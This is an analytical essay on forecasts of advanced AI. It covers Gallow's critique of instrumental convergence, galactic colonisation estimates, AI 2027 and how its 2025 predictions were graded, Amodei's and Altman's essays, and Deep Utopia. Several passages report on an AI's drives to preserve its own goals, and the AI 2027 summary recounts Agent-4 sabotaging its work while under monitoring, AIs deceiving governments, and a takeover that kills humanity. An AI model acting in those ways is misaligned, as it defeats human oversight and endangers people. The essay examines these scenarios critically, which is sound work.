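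When there are at least three options, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. Suppose act *A* leads to one certain outcome, while *B* and *C* could each lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability. The values of four outcomes tend to average out, so *B* and *C* are probably middling, while *A* is more likely to be very good or very bad. The best of several options is usually an extreme one. If the values follow a normal distribution, Sia chooses *A* about 40% of the time and *B* and *C* about 30% each. But however many options there are, this bias can't make *A* more likely than not, because *A* must be better than every other option and has only an even chance of being better than any particular one.

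Gallow saw little reason to think that this bias favours the goals on Bostrom's list. If anything, a machine that makes itself cleverer leaves more to chance, because it can't yet predict what its cleverer self will decide.

He found two more biases when Sia makes a series of choices. One is towards keeping options open. Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. It will stop on the first day only if it likes the first prize best, so with random desires there is a 90% chance that it will wait. The other bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia can alter itself now so that it will certainly take prize *a* later, or leave itself alone and then choose whichever of *a* and *b* it likes better. Altering itself leads to only one of the three possible worlds, and that world is the best one a third of the time, so Sia will leave its desires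 alone about two-thirds of the time.

Neither bias amounts to a drive to survive or to accumulate power. Gallow gives the example of a machine that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Because playing leads to more possible choices, a machine with random desires will often prefer it. He concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false", and that it gives at best weak support to the idea that a superintelligence would wipe us out by default. An outcome may be more likely than the alternatives and still be improbable. Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but both are unlikely.

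Bostrom's defenders can accept the proofs but reject the assumption that a machine's desires are chosen at random. Most of the desires Gallow considers are bizarre. A machine with one of them may care as much about whether it blinks a light at noon on Tuesday as about whether its factory gets built, and few things would be generally useful to such a machine. Gallow notes that earlier formal studies often excluded the machine's own choices from what it could care about, which makes general-purpose means look more attractive. Companies will presumably build machines that care about results, such as profits or mathematical proofs, and electricity helps with most of those.

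Gallow would probably not object to this reply, since he granted the randomness for the sake of argument and thought that a trained machine might well want to do what it was trained to do. But the reply matters for forecasting, because Bostrom's third route was supposed to work for someone who knew virtually nothing about a machine's goals. If it works only for goals that are about results, especially large and open-ended ones, the forecaster has to know whether the machine has such goals. She can learn that only by studying how people build such machines, which is also how she would follow Bostrom's first route.

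Other critics have attacked single steps. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that a rational agent must preserve its goals. They argue that an agent is irrational about means only if it neglects the means to a goal it has, and an agent that drops a goal no longer has it. This may well be correct about rationality, but it is less reassuring as a forecast. A machine that chooses by comparing expected results will compare them before it changes its goal, while it still has the old one. Judged by the old goal, the change will usually be a bad plan, so the machine will usually not make it, even if making it wouldn't be irrational.

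Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The obvious account is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this depends on which alternative the act is compared with. Buying a spare tyre makes a motorist more likely to arrive than doing nothing does, but less likely than taking the train. Sharadin holds that neither this probabilistic account nor its main rival will support the dangerous conclusions. Gallow avoids the problem by modelling only which available act has the highest expected utility, and he still derives very little of Bostrom's list.

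### Six hours of sunlight

Bostrom concluded from his list that an unopposed superintelligence with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources without limit. It would therefore send self-copying spacecraft in every direction, producing the growing sphere he had predicted in 1998. He added that even a machine whose goals concerned only its home planet might do this, because it could use distant matter to build defences.

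In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what this would take. They used a method they called exploratory engineering, looking for things that known physics allows and that people could plausibly build one day. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature already does, and to automate any task that anyone can perform. An acorn weighs about a gram and can turn sunlight and soil into a large structure that makes more acorns, so they thought it reasonable to suppose that a 30-gram machine, including its AI, could land on an asteroid and copy itself.

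Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet, turn its metal into mirrors and launch them into orbit round the sun, where the mirrors collect power for more mining. If each batch takes five years, Mercury is gone after 31 years, and most of it disappears in the last four. The mirrors then power magnetic guns or similar launchers, which fire probes directly at every galaxy they can reach. A probe coasts for most of the journey and carries a rocket only for braking.

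| Speed | Braking rocket | Mass of probe | Farthest target, in light years | Galaxies within reach | Energy for all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 4 billion | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ joules |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ joules |

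The sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. If the mirrors turn a third of that into useful power and the launchers waste half of what they receive, about 6.3 × 10²⁵ joules a second go into the probes. At that rate, the fusion plan, which needs the most energy, takes about six hours. With a replicator of 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, it takes about 11,400 years, which is still short compared with a journey of billions of years.

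Armstrong and Sandberg thought their weakest assumptions were about rockets and dust. The mass of a rocket grows exponentially with the speed it has to lose. A fission rocket that had to slow 30 grams from 99% of light speed to rest would weigh more than Jupiter, which is why the table pairs fission with the lowest speed. At 99% of light speed, a speck of dust of about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe, so they proposed sending forty probes to each galaxy to be fairly sure that one arrived. The number of probes needed also rises exponentially with the density of dangerous dust. By their formula, if that dust were ten times as dense, the farthest galaxies would need about 700 trillion probes each. They admitted that it would then be hard to get beyond the Milky Way's immediate neighbours.

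### Ceilings and floors

Forecasters can say more about the next ten billion years than about the next fifty, because they can often put limits on a distant state that hold whatever route leads there. If physicists are right about the speed of light, nothing started today, even by a superintelligence, can affect anything more than a thousand light years away within the next thousand years. The expansion of the universe sets another limit, since it carries distant galaxies away faster than any probe can follow. Even at 99% of light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg's hypothetical probes would reach only about one in forty of the bright galaxies in the observable universe.

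Timing errors also matter much less over such distances. An error of a thousand years would ruin any of Kurzweil's forecasts, but if the mining of Mercury starts in 3100 instead of 2100, the probes will still reach almost the same galaxies.

These limits only set a maximum, though, and a forecast of expansion also needs a minimum. Physics allows a civilization to fill four billion galaxies, but it also allows one to stay on Earth and die there.

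Armstrong and Sandberg therefore also had to argue that somebody would want to go. Some groups would want to settle space for its own sake, and others to escape whoever was in charge. A government might send "police probes" to stop them. Any civilization might spread out to survive disasters, or to reach the galaxies before somebody else did. This argument doesn't depend on Bostrom's claim that almost every mind would want resources. If 500 groups are able to launch probes, and each independently has a 1% chance of wanting to, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%.

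But it does require many groups, none of which can stop the others. Bostrom's growing sphere belongs to a single superintelligence with no rivals. If one machine controls everything, the forecaster must again ask whether its desires would favour expansion. Gallow's results suggest that the forecaster can't answer that just by reflecting on rationality.

The absence of any sign of aliens is also some evidence about whether civilizations expand. Armstrong and Sandberg wrote their paper to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of aliens when they have had so much time to spread. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. At 99% of the speed of light, with a start five billion years ago, they could have come from 388 million. If *n* civilizations have arisen within range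 and each had a probability *p* of expanding noticeably, the chance of an empty-looking sky is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *n* is 100, even a *p* of 5% makes that chance about 0.6%, so someone who thinks civilizations are common has good reason to doubt that they usually expand. If ours is the only one so far, we can't infer anything from the empty sky about what it will do.

The qualification "in a way that we would notice" matters because Armstrong and Sandberg thought that settlers could hide quite easily. Police probes might leave every star untouched and do nothing for billions of years except prevent anyone else from building. A universe full of these probes would count as colonised, but it would be hard to tell from an unvisited one by looking at the night sky.

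The calculation also doesn't depend on who sends the probes or what they build when they arrive. The senders could be our descendants, or machines that had killed our descendants. A sphere four billion light years in radius might contain vast numbers of happy people, or only computers calculating the digits of pi.

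## AI 2027 and the futures described by heads of AI companies

Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation skips the next few decades. People in or near the AI companies have written mostly about those decades, and three of their descriptions became widely known. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay on the benefits of AI in October 2024. Five forecasters, led by a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" followed that June. Amodei and Altman expect life to get much better if things go well. *AI 2027* has two endings, and in one of them nearly everyone is dead by the end of 2030.

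### Two drafts and twenty-five exercises

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in dated chapters. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before. Eli Lifland had ranked first in a forecasting competition run by RAND, a research institute. Thomas Larsen had worked on AI safety and policy, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who reviewed Hanson's book, rewrote their text to make it more engaging.

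The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded it and repeated the process. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and collected comments from more than 100 readers. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", and wanted theirs to be concrete enough for people to check later. Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021. He got many things wrong, but foresaw training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports.

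Many readers took the title to mean that the group expected superhuman AI in 2027. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year, but that their medians were somewhat later. For example, suppose a forecaster thinks superhuman AI has a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is an 80% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of that year, and her median is 2030.

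### From monthly figures to a paragraph

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI systems to speed up its own research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues measure the speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and 50 in September. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a system called Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal human speed. Its research still goes only four times as fast, because experiments need computing time that extra programmers can't supply.

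Meanwhile, Chinese spies steal an earlier model. By September, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, but its training has led it to put success and influence ahead of honesty. It plans to build a successor loyal to Agent-4. Weaker AI systems that monitor it detect signs of sabotage, and someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of ten has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

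In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the trust of nearly everyone in government. American and Chinese AIs persuade their governments to enter an arms race and then, in 2029, to sign a peace treaty. The treaty replaces both AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which serves neither country. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that kill almost everybody. By 2035 datacenters and laboratories cover the Earth, and human-like creatures sit in offices approving of everything.

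In the slowdown ending, two members change their votes. Researchers cut off the copies of Agent-4 from their shared memory, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut them down. They then train models that reason in readable English, and build an obedient superintelligence by April 2028. It makes a bargain with its Chinese counterpart, which hides the real terms from China's leaders, and the two AIs again design Consensus-1. By 2029 many diseases are curable and people receive a basic income. In 2030 a bloodless coup brings elections to China, the United States dominates a world government, and people start to settle the solar system.

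AI 2027 becomes much less detailed as it moves further into the future. It has a chapter for each month of 2027, with estimates of computing power, staff and public opinion. In the race ending, the following years get a chapter each, with few figures beyond a million new robots a month and a Dow Jones index above one million. A single paragraph covers 2030 to 2035. The slowdown ending keeps its monthly chapters for seven months after superintelligence arrives, but they are about summits, treaty inspections and an election, which people could follow from the news. The years after that get a few paragraphs each, and the last sentence describes the new age as "unimaginably amazing in almost every way". Vinge also said that the world after the singularity was beyond imagining, though he was less optimistic about it.

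Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they become less certain as their story proceeds. They think the changes they place in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. By October 2027 in the story, they compare their task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Yudkowsky and Soares forecast only the result, but Kokotajlo's group thought *AI 2027* would have lost much of its value if they had claimed only that the machine would find some way to win.

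The two endings of AI 2027 together rule out little about whether people survive, and AI 2027 gives no odds for either. In both endings, factories make about a million robots a month by the end of 2028, the American and Chinese AIs strike a deal and deceive at least one government about it, a single jointly built system enforces the deal, and machines or people are spreading into space soon after 2030. A world in which many rival superintelligences compete for decades, or one in which AI research slows down, would contradict both endings.

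### Grading 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first nine months of the story with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, rates the pace of progress on each measure. A pace of 1 means progress was on schedule, and 0.5 means it was half as fast as predicted.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
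|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They had fifteen quantitative predictions. Seven were about computing power, so they averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating, and got about 65% of the story's pace. Without the grouping, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. In the story, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, 32 months after April 2025. At 65% of that pace it would take 49 months and arrive in mid-2029. At 84% it would take 38 months and arrive in mid-2028, almost a year earlier.

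The graders preferred the later date. They also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the period between the full automation of coding and superintelligence to mid-2028 through mid-2030. In their more cautious personal forecasts, Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

Two of the grades for AI 2027's predictions depend on which forecast progress is compared with. One measure was the length of programming task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. Progress on it ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of AI 2027's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. A critic could fairly judge the forecast by the published curve, but the corrected one is a better test of whether the reasoning was sound.

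The other was the progress multiplier. After *AI 2027* came out, METR, which tests AI systems, reported a trial in which programmers worked more slowly when allowed to use AI tools. The graders then decided that they had overestimated the multiplier for early 2025. Their new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year, so compared with that original estimate, the multiplier had hardly moved. In a later exchange on Second Thoughts, someone replying on the graders' behalf explained that the 17% figure for this measure came mostly from their having revised the level, not the rate, and added that revenue had since moved further ahead of the forecast. The scenario depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the graders had worse data for this measure than for any other. "We really wish we had better estimates of uplift," they wrote in another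 reply, on the AI Futures Project blog.

The AI 2027 team judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace. As predicted, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, and the agents bungled tasks. The team admitted that one passage, on how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when it was published. A reader pointed out that the team had never defined "frequently" in its prediction that companies would frequently update their models, and gave the prediction a B or B minus.

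All these grades concern the years before superintelligence. A good score for 2025 supports the group's method of extending trends, but the endings depend on guesses about what goals Agent-4 would have and how governments would respond. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can yet grade the claims about whether models are aligned, meaning that they have the goals their makers intended. In the race ending, most people believe until mid-2030 that the AIs are aligned, so even if the predictions for 2028 and 2029 earned excellent grades, people still would not know whether they could trust the AIs.

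Test scores are also a weaker guide to when human-level AI will arrive than they seem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone who doubts that the tests measure the right thing can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take a long time.

### A century of medicine in ten years

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which shares its title with the book chapter about Kurzweil, is a conditional forecast. Amodei assumes that "powerful AI" arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026, and asks what the following five to ten years could be like if everything goes right.

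He defines powerful AI more carefully than most writers. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer in every way a person can, work on its own for days or weeks, and direct laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies, separately or together, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

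Amodei rejects what he calls "the Singularity", the idea that such a country would transform everything in days. He lists five things that would hold it back. Cells grow and animals age at their own speed. Some questions need data that nobody has, so cleverer physicists would still have to wait for a bigger particle accelerator. Even a vastly better mind could predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and governments slow change, and the laws of physics set absolute limits. He expects AI to find ways round most of these obstacles in time, for instance by designing cell experiments that replace animal experiments.

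Biology is his main example. He estimates that major discoveries, such as a new way to edit genes, come about once a year and drive more than half of all progress in the field. A small number of people make these discoveries, often years after they first became possible, which suggests to him that the limit is a shortage of talent. If AI made them ten times as often, biologists would get 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He is open to a thousand years of progress in that time but very sceptical of a hundred years' worth in a single year, because experiments have to be done in sequence.

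From this he predicts reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He writes that on an aggressive timetable, all this could happen seven to twelve years after the essay, between 2031 and 2036. He leaves out mind uploading because he thinks it would take longer.

He says that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which puts people on track to eliminate most cancer this century, and that a reduction of 95% or more seems possible. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, but a 95% fall would take 148 years. The compressed century would therefore achieve most of the reduction he hopes for, but the rest would require faster progress than the trend he cites. He also describes a "dream scenario" in which poor countries grow by 20% a year, which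 he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of $2,000, income per person would reach only about $5,000 after five years, and matching China would take about ten, even if the population stayed the same.

His argument about lifespan is weaker. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, so he considers another doubling "on trend". But as he says, most of the first doubling came from preventing early deaths, especially of children. Doctors have much less experience of slowing ageing. He offers some evidence that ageing can be slowed, including drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%.

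Amodei becomes less definite as he moves from medicine to politics. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace, and he calls his suggestions for improving courts and public services "somewhat vague ideas". His list of obstacles makes this unsurprising, because more intelligence helps a lot with finding a drug but much less with persuading a government to give up power.

### Lakes and robots

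Altman's much shorter essay begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is a boundary that outsiders can't see past, but Altman goes on to describe what comes after it. He says that 2025 brought agents that can do real cognitive work, that 2026 will likely bring systems that can work out novel insights, and that 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. In the 2030s, he expects intelligence and energy to become extremely abundant. He also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks the world will get rich so fast that people can consider policies they could never afford before.

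Much of the essay reassures readers that people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, and that many will choose to live much as they do now. He expects people to get used to each wonder quickly and then ask for the next, so change will look enormous in retrospect but manageable to those living through it. He says it is hard even to imagine what scientists will have discovered by 2035, then suggests that people might go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting to colonise space the next.

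The clairvoyance test gives mixed results for all three works.

| Claim | When | Could a clairvoyant judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: a tenth of Americans consider an AI "a close friend" | July 2027 | Yes, if a survey asks them |
| *AI 2027*, race ending: biological weapons kill nearly everyone | Mid-2030 | Yes |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending: the new age is "unimaginably amazing" | After 2030 | No |
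| Amodei: cancer cases and deaths fall by 95% | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Yes, once someone fixes the starting date |
| Amodei: people live to about 150 | The same | Yes, but nobody else could by then |
| Amodei: everyone's brain can "behave a bit better" | The same | No |
| Altman: AI has novel insights | 2026 | No, because he doesn't say how novel |
| Altman: robots do tasks in the real world | 2027 | Yes, but they already did |
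| Altman: people still love their families and swim in lakes | 2030s | Yes |

Altman said that 2027 "may" see robots that can do tasks in the real world. Industrial robots have done so since 1961, when General Motors put one to work in a factory. Altman surely meant something more capable, such as a machine that can do many household jobs, but he didn't specify that. Because he said only "may", his statement would also be compatible with such robots never arriving.

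Amodei's claim about lifespan would take decades to confirm directly, because someone who was 80 in 2036 could not turn 150 until 2106. If he was right, doctors would see early signs, such as a sharp fall in death rates among people in their eighties, and he could have made the prediction checkable by naming one. His starting date is a bigger problem, because his forecasts run from the arrival of powerful AI and systems already meet parts of his definition. If people can't agree on when systems met all of it, they can't agree on when his forecasts fall due.

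The sentence about lakes makes a substantial claim, although it looks like the emptiest in the table. It implies that the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which almost nobody survives, will not happen. Altman gives no argument for this. Readers who already think human extinction is unlikely will not notice the claim, but others will find it the boldest in the essay.

### Sales talk and good stories

Critics suspect that all three works persuade people for the wrong reasons. In *The AI Con* (2025), for example, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that promises of paradise and warnings of doom both help AI companies by making their products seem more powerful than they are.

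Amodei anticipated something like this in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he says that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about AI's benefits, and gives this as one reason he had said little about them before. He wrote the essay anyway because he thought people need something to hope for as well as something to fear. He still had a conflict of interest. Six weeks after the essay appeared, Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion in Anthropic. Altman's essay is also good publicity for what OpenAI sells, and it doesn't discuss this conflict.

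The objection is weaker against Kokotajlo. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later dropped the condition.) He and his colleagues might still have gained attention and influence from a frightening story.

Amodei and Altman have a financial interest in AI, which is a good reason not to take their word about its future. That interest matters more in Altman's case, because he mostly asks readers to trust that he can see what is coming. Amodei gives his reasons for expecting rapid progress in biology, and a biologist can assess them without having to trust him.

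The other objection is that a vivid story seems more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. The second group's estimates were about three times as high on average, although an invasion was only one of the ways a suspension could come about. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension that the first group had apparently not thought of.

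*AI 2027* is full of details like the invasion. Each step helps explain the next, and a gifted writer went over the prose. Lifland replied to this kind of worry in an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He agreed that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but thought it valuable to work out specific hypotheses even when any particular one is unlikely. The group also promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. This is a sensible remedy, since a reader who knows five vivid stories is less likely to be swayed too much by any one of them.

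Lifland's defence works for people who use the scenario as he does, to notice connections and find mistakes, but less well for people who read it once and remember the ending. Tversky and Kahneman's result can also count in the scenario's favour. If the first group gave a low estimate because they hadn't thought of Poland, they would have learned something true from the story about how a break might happen. Similarly, someone who has never thought about how an AI company could lose control of its own research may underestimate the probability of that outcome, and could learn from *AI 2027* without believing its plot.

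### What they added in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei published a second long essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". It keeps his definition of powerful AI but is mostly about dangers, including machines that pursue their own goals, terrorists with biological weapons, dictators, and mass unemployment. He was fairly definite about the near future, repeating his warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, but he added little to what he had written in 2024 about life in a world that had survived the dangers. Altman, who had written in 2025 that the takeoff had started, went further in July 2026 and announced that the singularity was under way, but he said nothing new about what the world would be like afterwards.

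The *AI 2027* group turned to what people should do. They had said in the scenario that they recommended neither ending and would later give quite different advice. In July 2026 Larsen publicly argued for a slower path. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes him on a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. The report behind the plan recommends a deal among the major powers, with a slowdown that the United States and China could each verify. This advice depends on a forecast, because a slowdown is worth the trouble only if a slow transition would probably turn out better than a fast one.

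By late 2026 the three had become more definite about how close superhuman AI was and what could go wrong on the way, but hardly more definite about the world afterwards.

### The account without a break

Two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month as *AI 2027*. They argue that AI will change the world over decades rather than suddenly, through institutions that people continue to control. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

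Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method from the products that companies build with it, and both of these from the slow process by which people adopt the products and reorganise their work. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s but gained little from them for about forty years, because they had to learn to redesign whole factories around many small motors instead of a single steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and banks to take as long to adopt AI, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They also think that much useful knowledge comes only from trying things out on real people and organisations, which faster thinking can't speed up. Amodei expects several of the same obstacles to slow progress, but only to a century's worth in ten years, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep it near its usual speed.

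Slow adoption is a strong argument against Altman's rapid abundance, but a weaker one against *AI 2027*. In that story, the intelligence explosion takes place inside one company, OpenBrain, which is eager to use its own product and doesn't need hospitals or courts to change anything. Only obstacles inside AI research itself could stop the explosion. *AI 2027* already allows for one such obstacle, since its thousands of superhuman programmers speed up research only fourfold. If anyone could measure the multiplier well, we would know whether the scenario allows for enough.

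Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A tournament could settle the forecasting claim once someone had defined "meaningfully". Another sceptic, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, predicts among other things that by the end of 2027 nothing "particularly scary" will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. Naming a year helps, but nobody could judge the first of these predictions without knowing what he considers scary.

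In November 2025 people from both sides published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* about what they agreed on. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds a strong form of general AI, able to do nearly everything that people do. Such an AI would not be normal if somebody built and deployed it in the near future, they agreed, but this might not happen this decade. Most of their disagreement is therefore about whether it will happen soon and how quickly anything would follow. Narayanan and Kapoor don't describe their own version of the world after superintelligence, because they doubt that the concept of superintelligence is useful for thinking about the foreseeable future.

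## Bostrom's Deep Utopia and accounts of what life would be like

Critics who ask what life after a singularity would be like often want to know how people would spend their days. In his essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei listed diseases that people would no longer catch and incomes that would rise, but he said little about daily life.

In *Deep Utopia*, a book about life after a singularity, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth and power it brings. In that world, nobody's work serves any practical purpose, and people can change human nature as they like. Bostrom asks what the point of their lives would be. Most of the book is a week of lectures by a professor called Bostrom, with interruptions from students and a long tale about a rich man who leaves his fortune to a room heater.

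### From no jobs to no chores

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom describes a "solved world". He assumes that it has reached technological maturity, meaning its inhabitants have nearly all the control over nature that physics allows. He distinguishes five kinds of utopia, most of which go further than the one before.

| Kind of utopia | What people are free of |
|---|---|
| Governance and culture | Bad laws and cruel customs |
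| Post-scarcity | Shortages of goods |
| Post-work | Jobs |
| Post-instrumental | Having to do anything at all for the sake of its result |
| Plastic | The bodies and minds they were born with, if they want others |

Scott Alexander reviewed the book on the successor to his blog Slate Star Codex. He reports Bostrom's view that most earlier utopian writers imagined shallow utopias, where people still fall ill and die but everyone has good free health care.

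In what Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, except perhaps a few jobs, such as a priest's, that people want a human to do. Calum Chace, who writes about AI, explains in his review that people could still live meaningful lives by being creative, having fun and doing unpaid work they enjoyed.

Deep redundancy is stranger because it affects hobbies too. Many hobbies are partly work. A gardener wants flowers, a shopper wants clothes that suit her, and someone on a treadmill wants a healthy heart. At technological maturity, a robot could grow better flowers, software could predict the shopper's taste better than she could and choose her clothes, and a pill could replace the treadmill. People could still garden, shop and exercise, but they wouldn't need to do so to get the results. Daniel Smith, a blogger for the Times of Israel, gives the example of Bill Gates, who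 doesn't have to work but still has to brush his teeth. In a post-instrumental utopia, his teeth would be clean before he noticed. Chace explains that even parenting might become redundant, because robots could be better parents and raising children would take up only a small part of a very long life.

In a plastic utopia, people would no longer need to garden for enjoyment, because they could adjust their brains to feel the same enjoyment without the garden. They could use the same technology to remove any despair at being useless, along with the feeling that anything is missing. Readers disagree about whether that solves the problem or makes it worse.

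### What Bostrom thinks would remain

Bostrom lists five sources of value that a solved world would still have. One is pleasure, which could be far more intense and lasting than anything people feel now. Another is what he calls the texture of experience. People could take pleasure in beauty, for example, or in understanding a deep theorem, instead of feeling good about nothing in particular. A third is doing things for their own sake, as a child does when she spins until she is dizzy.

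Bostrom's other two sources give people goals. A golfer's goal is to get a ball into a hole by hitting it with a club herself, under the rules, so a robot that carried the ball there wouldn't help. Bostrom calls this artificial purpose. Such a purpose survives deep redundancy, but the golfer would know that she had adopted the goal in order to have one. Other people can provide a purpose that feels less arbitrary. If a grandmother wants a letter that her grandson wrote himself, a better letter from a machine won't please her. Similarly, only the members of a community can carry on its traditions.

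This is a fairly good answer to someone who fears there would be nothing left to do. It will satisfy her less if she thinks a life needs achievements that matter to people in trouble, because a solved world has very few such people.

Bostrom describes life in a solved world without forecasting that one will come about, so someone who thinks that very unlikely could still accept his description. He doesn't set a date either, and The Independent reports that this future could be years or millennia away. In Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Hanson quotes a reviewer who complained that Bostrom surveys all the possible answers instead of attempting specific predictions. The complaint misunderstands the book's purpose, although Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) also finds Bostrom cautious about endorsing particular features of a utopia.

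Bostrom relies on some conditional predictions about technology. If engineers with superintelligent help still couldn't cure depression reliably after ten thousand years, he would have been wrong about how malleable minds are. His conclusions about value can't be tested this way. The clairvoyant could see who gardened, who played golf and what happened in every brain, but she would still have to judge whether those lives were worth living. Wording the question better wouldn't help her, because people who agree on all the physical facts can disagree about what makes a life good.

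### Roast goose and stories without trouble

Readers often dislike pictures of a good future even when they can't say what is wrong with them. George Orwell, writing in the weekly Tribune as John Freeman (1943), tried to explain this in an essay now known as "Can Socialists Be Happy?". He observed that everyone wants to abolish war, poverty, dirt and disease, as H. G. Wells had done in his fiction, but hardly anyone wanted to live in the worlds Wells described. Orwell also noted that Christian writers could describe hell in convincing detail but fell back on words like "bliss" for heaven. He thought Charles Dickens described happiness much more convincingly with the Cratchits, the poor family in *A Christmas Carol*, because they were happy about having enough to eat for once.

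Orwell concluded that people can't describe happiness, and perhaps can't imagine it, except by contrast. Overworked peasants pictured heaven as endless rest. Medieval poets praised spring because it brought fresh meat and vegetables after months of salt pork. He compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache.

The toothache comparison combines a claim about imagination with a claim about happiness. A man whose toothache has stopped will soon cease to rejoice, so a novelist can't write much about his freedom from pain. But he is still better off without the toothache. Orwell wanted to abolish poverty and war, and thought that socialists should aim at human brotherhood and make predictions "only in broad terms".

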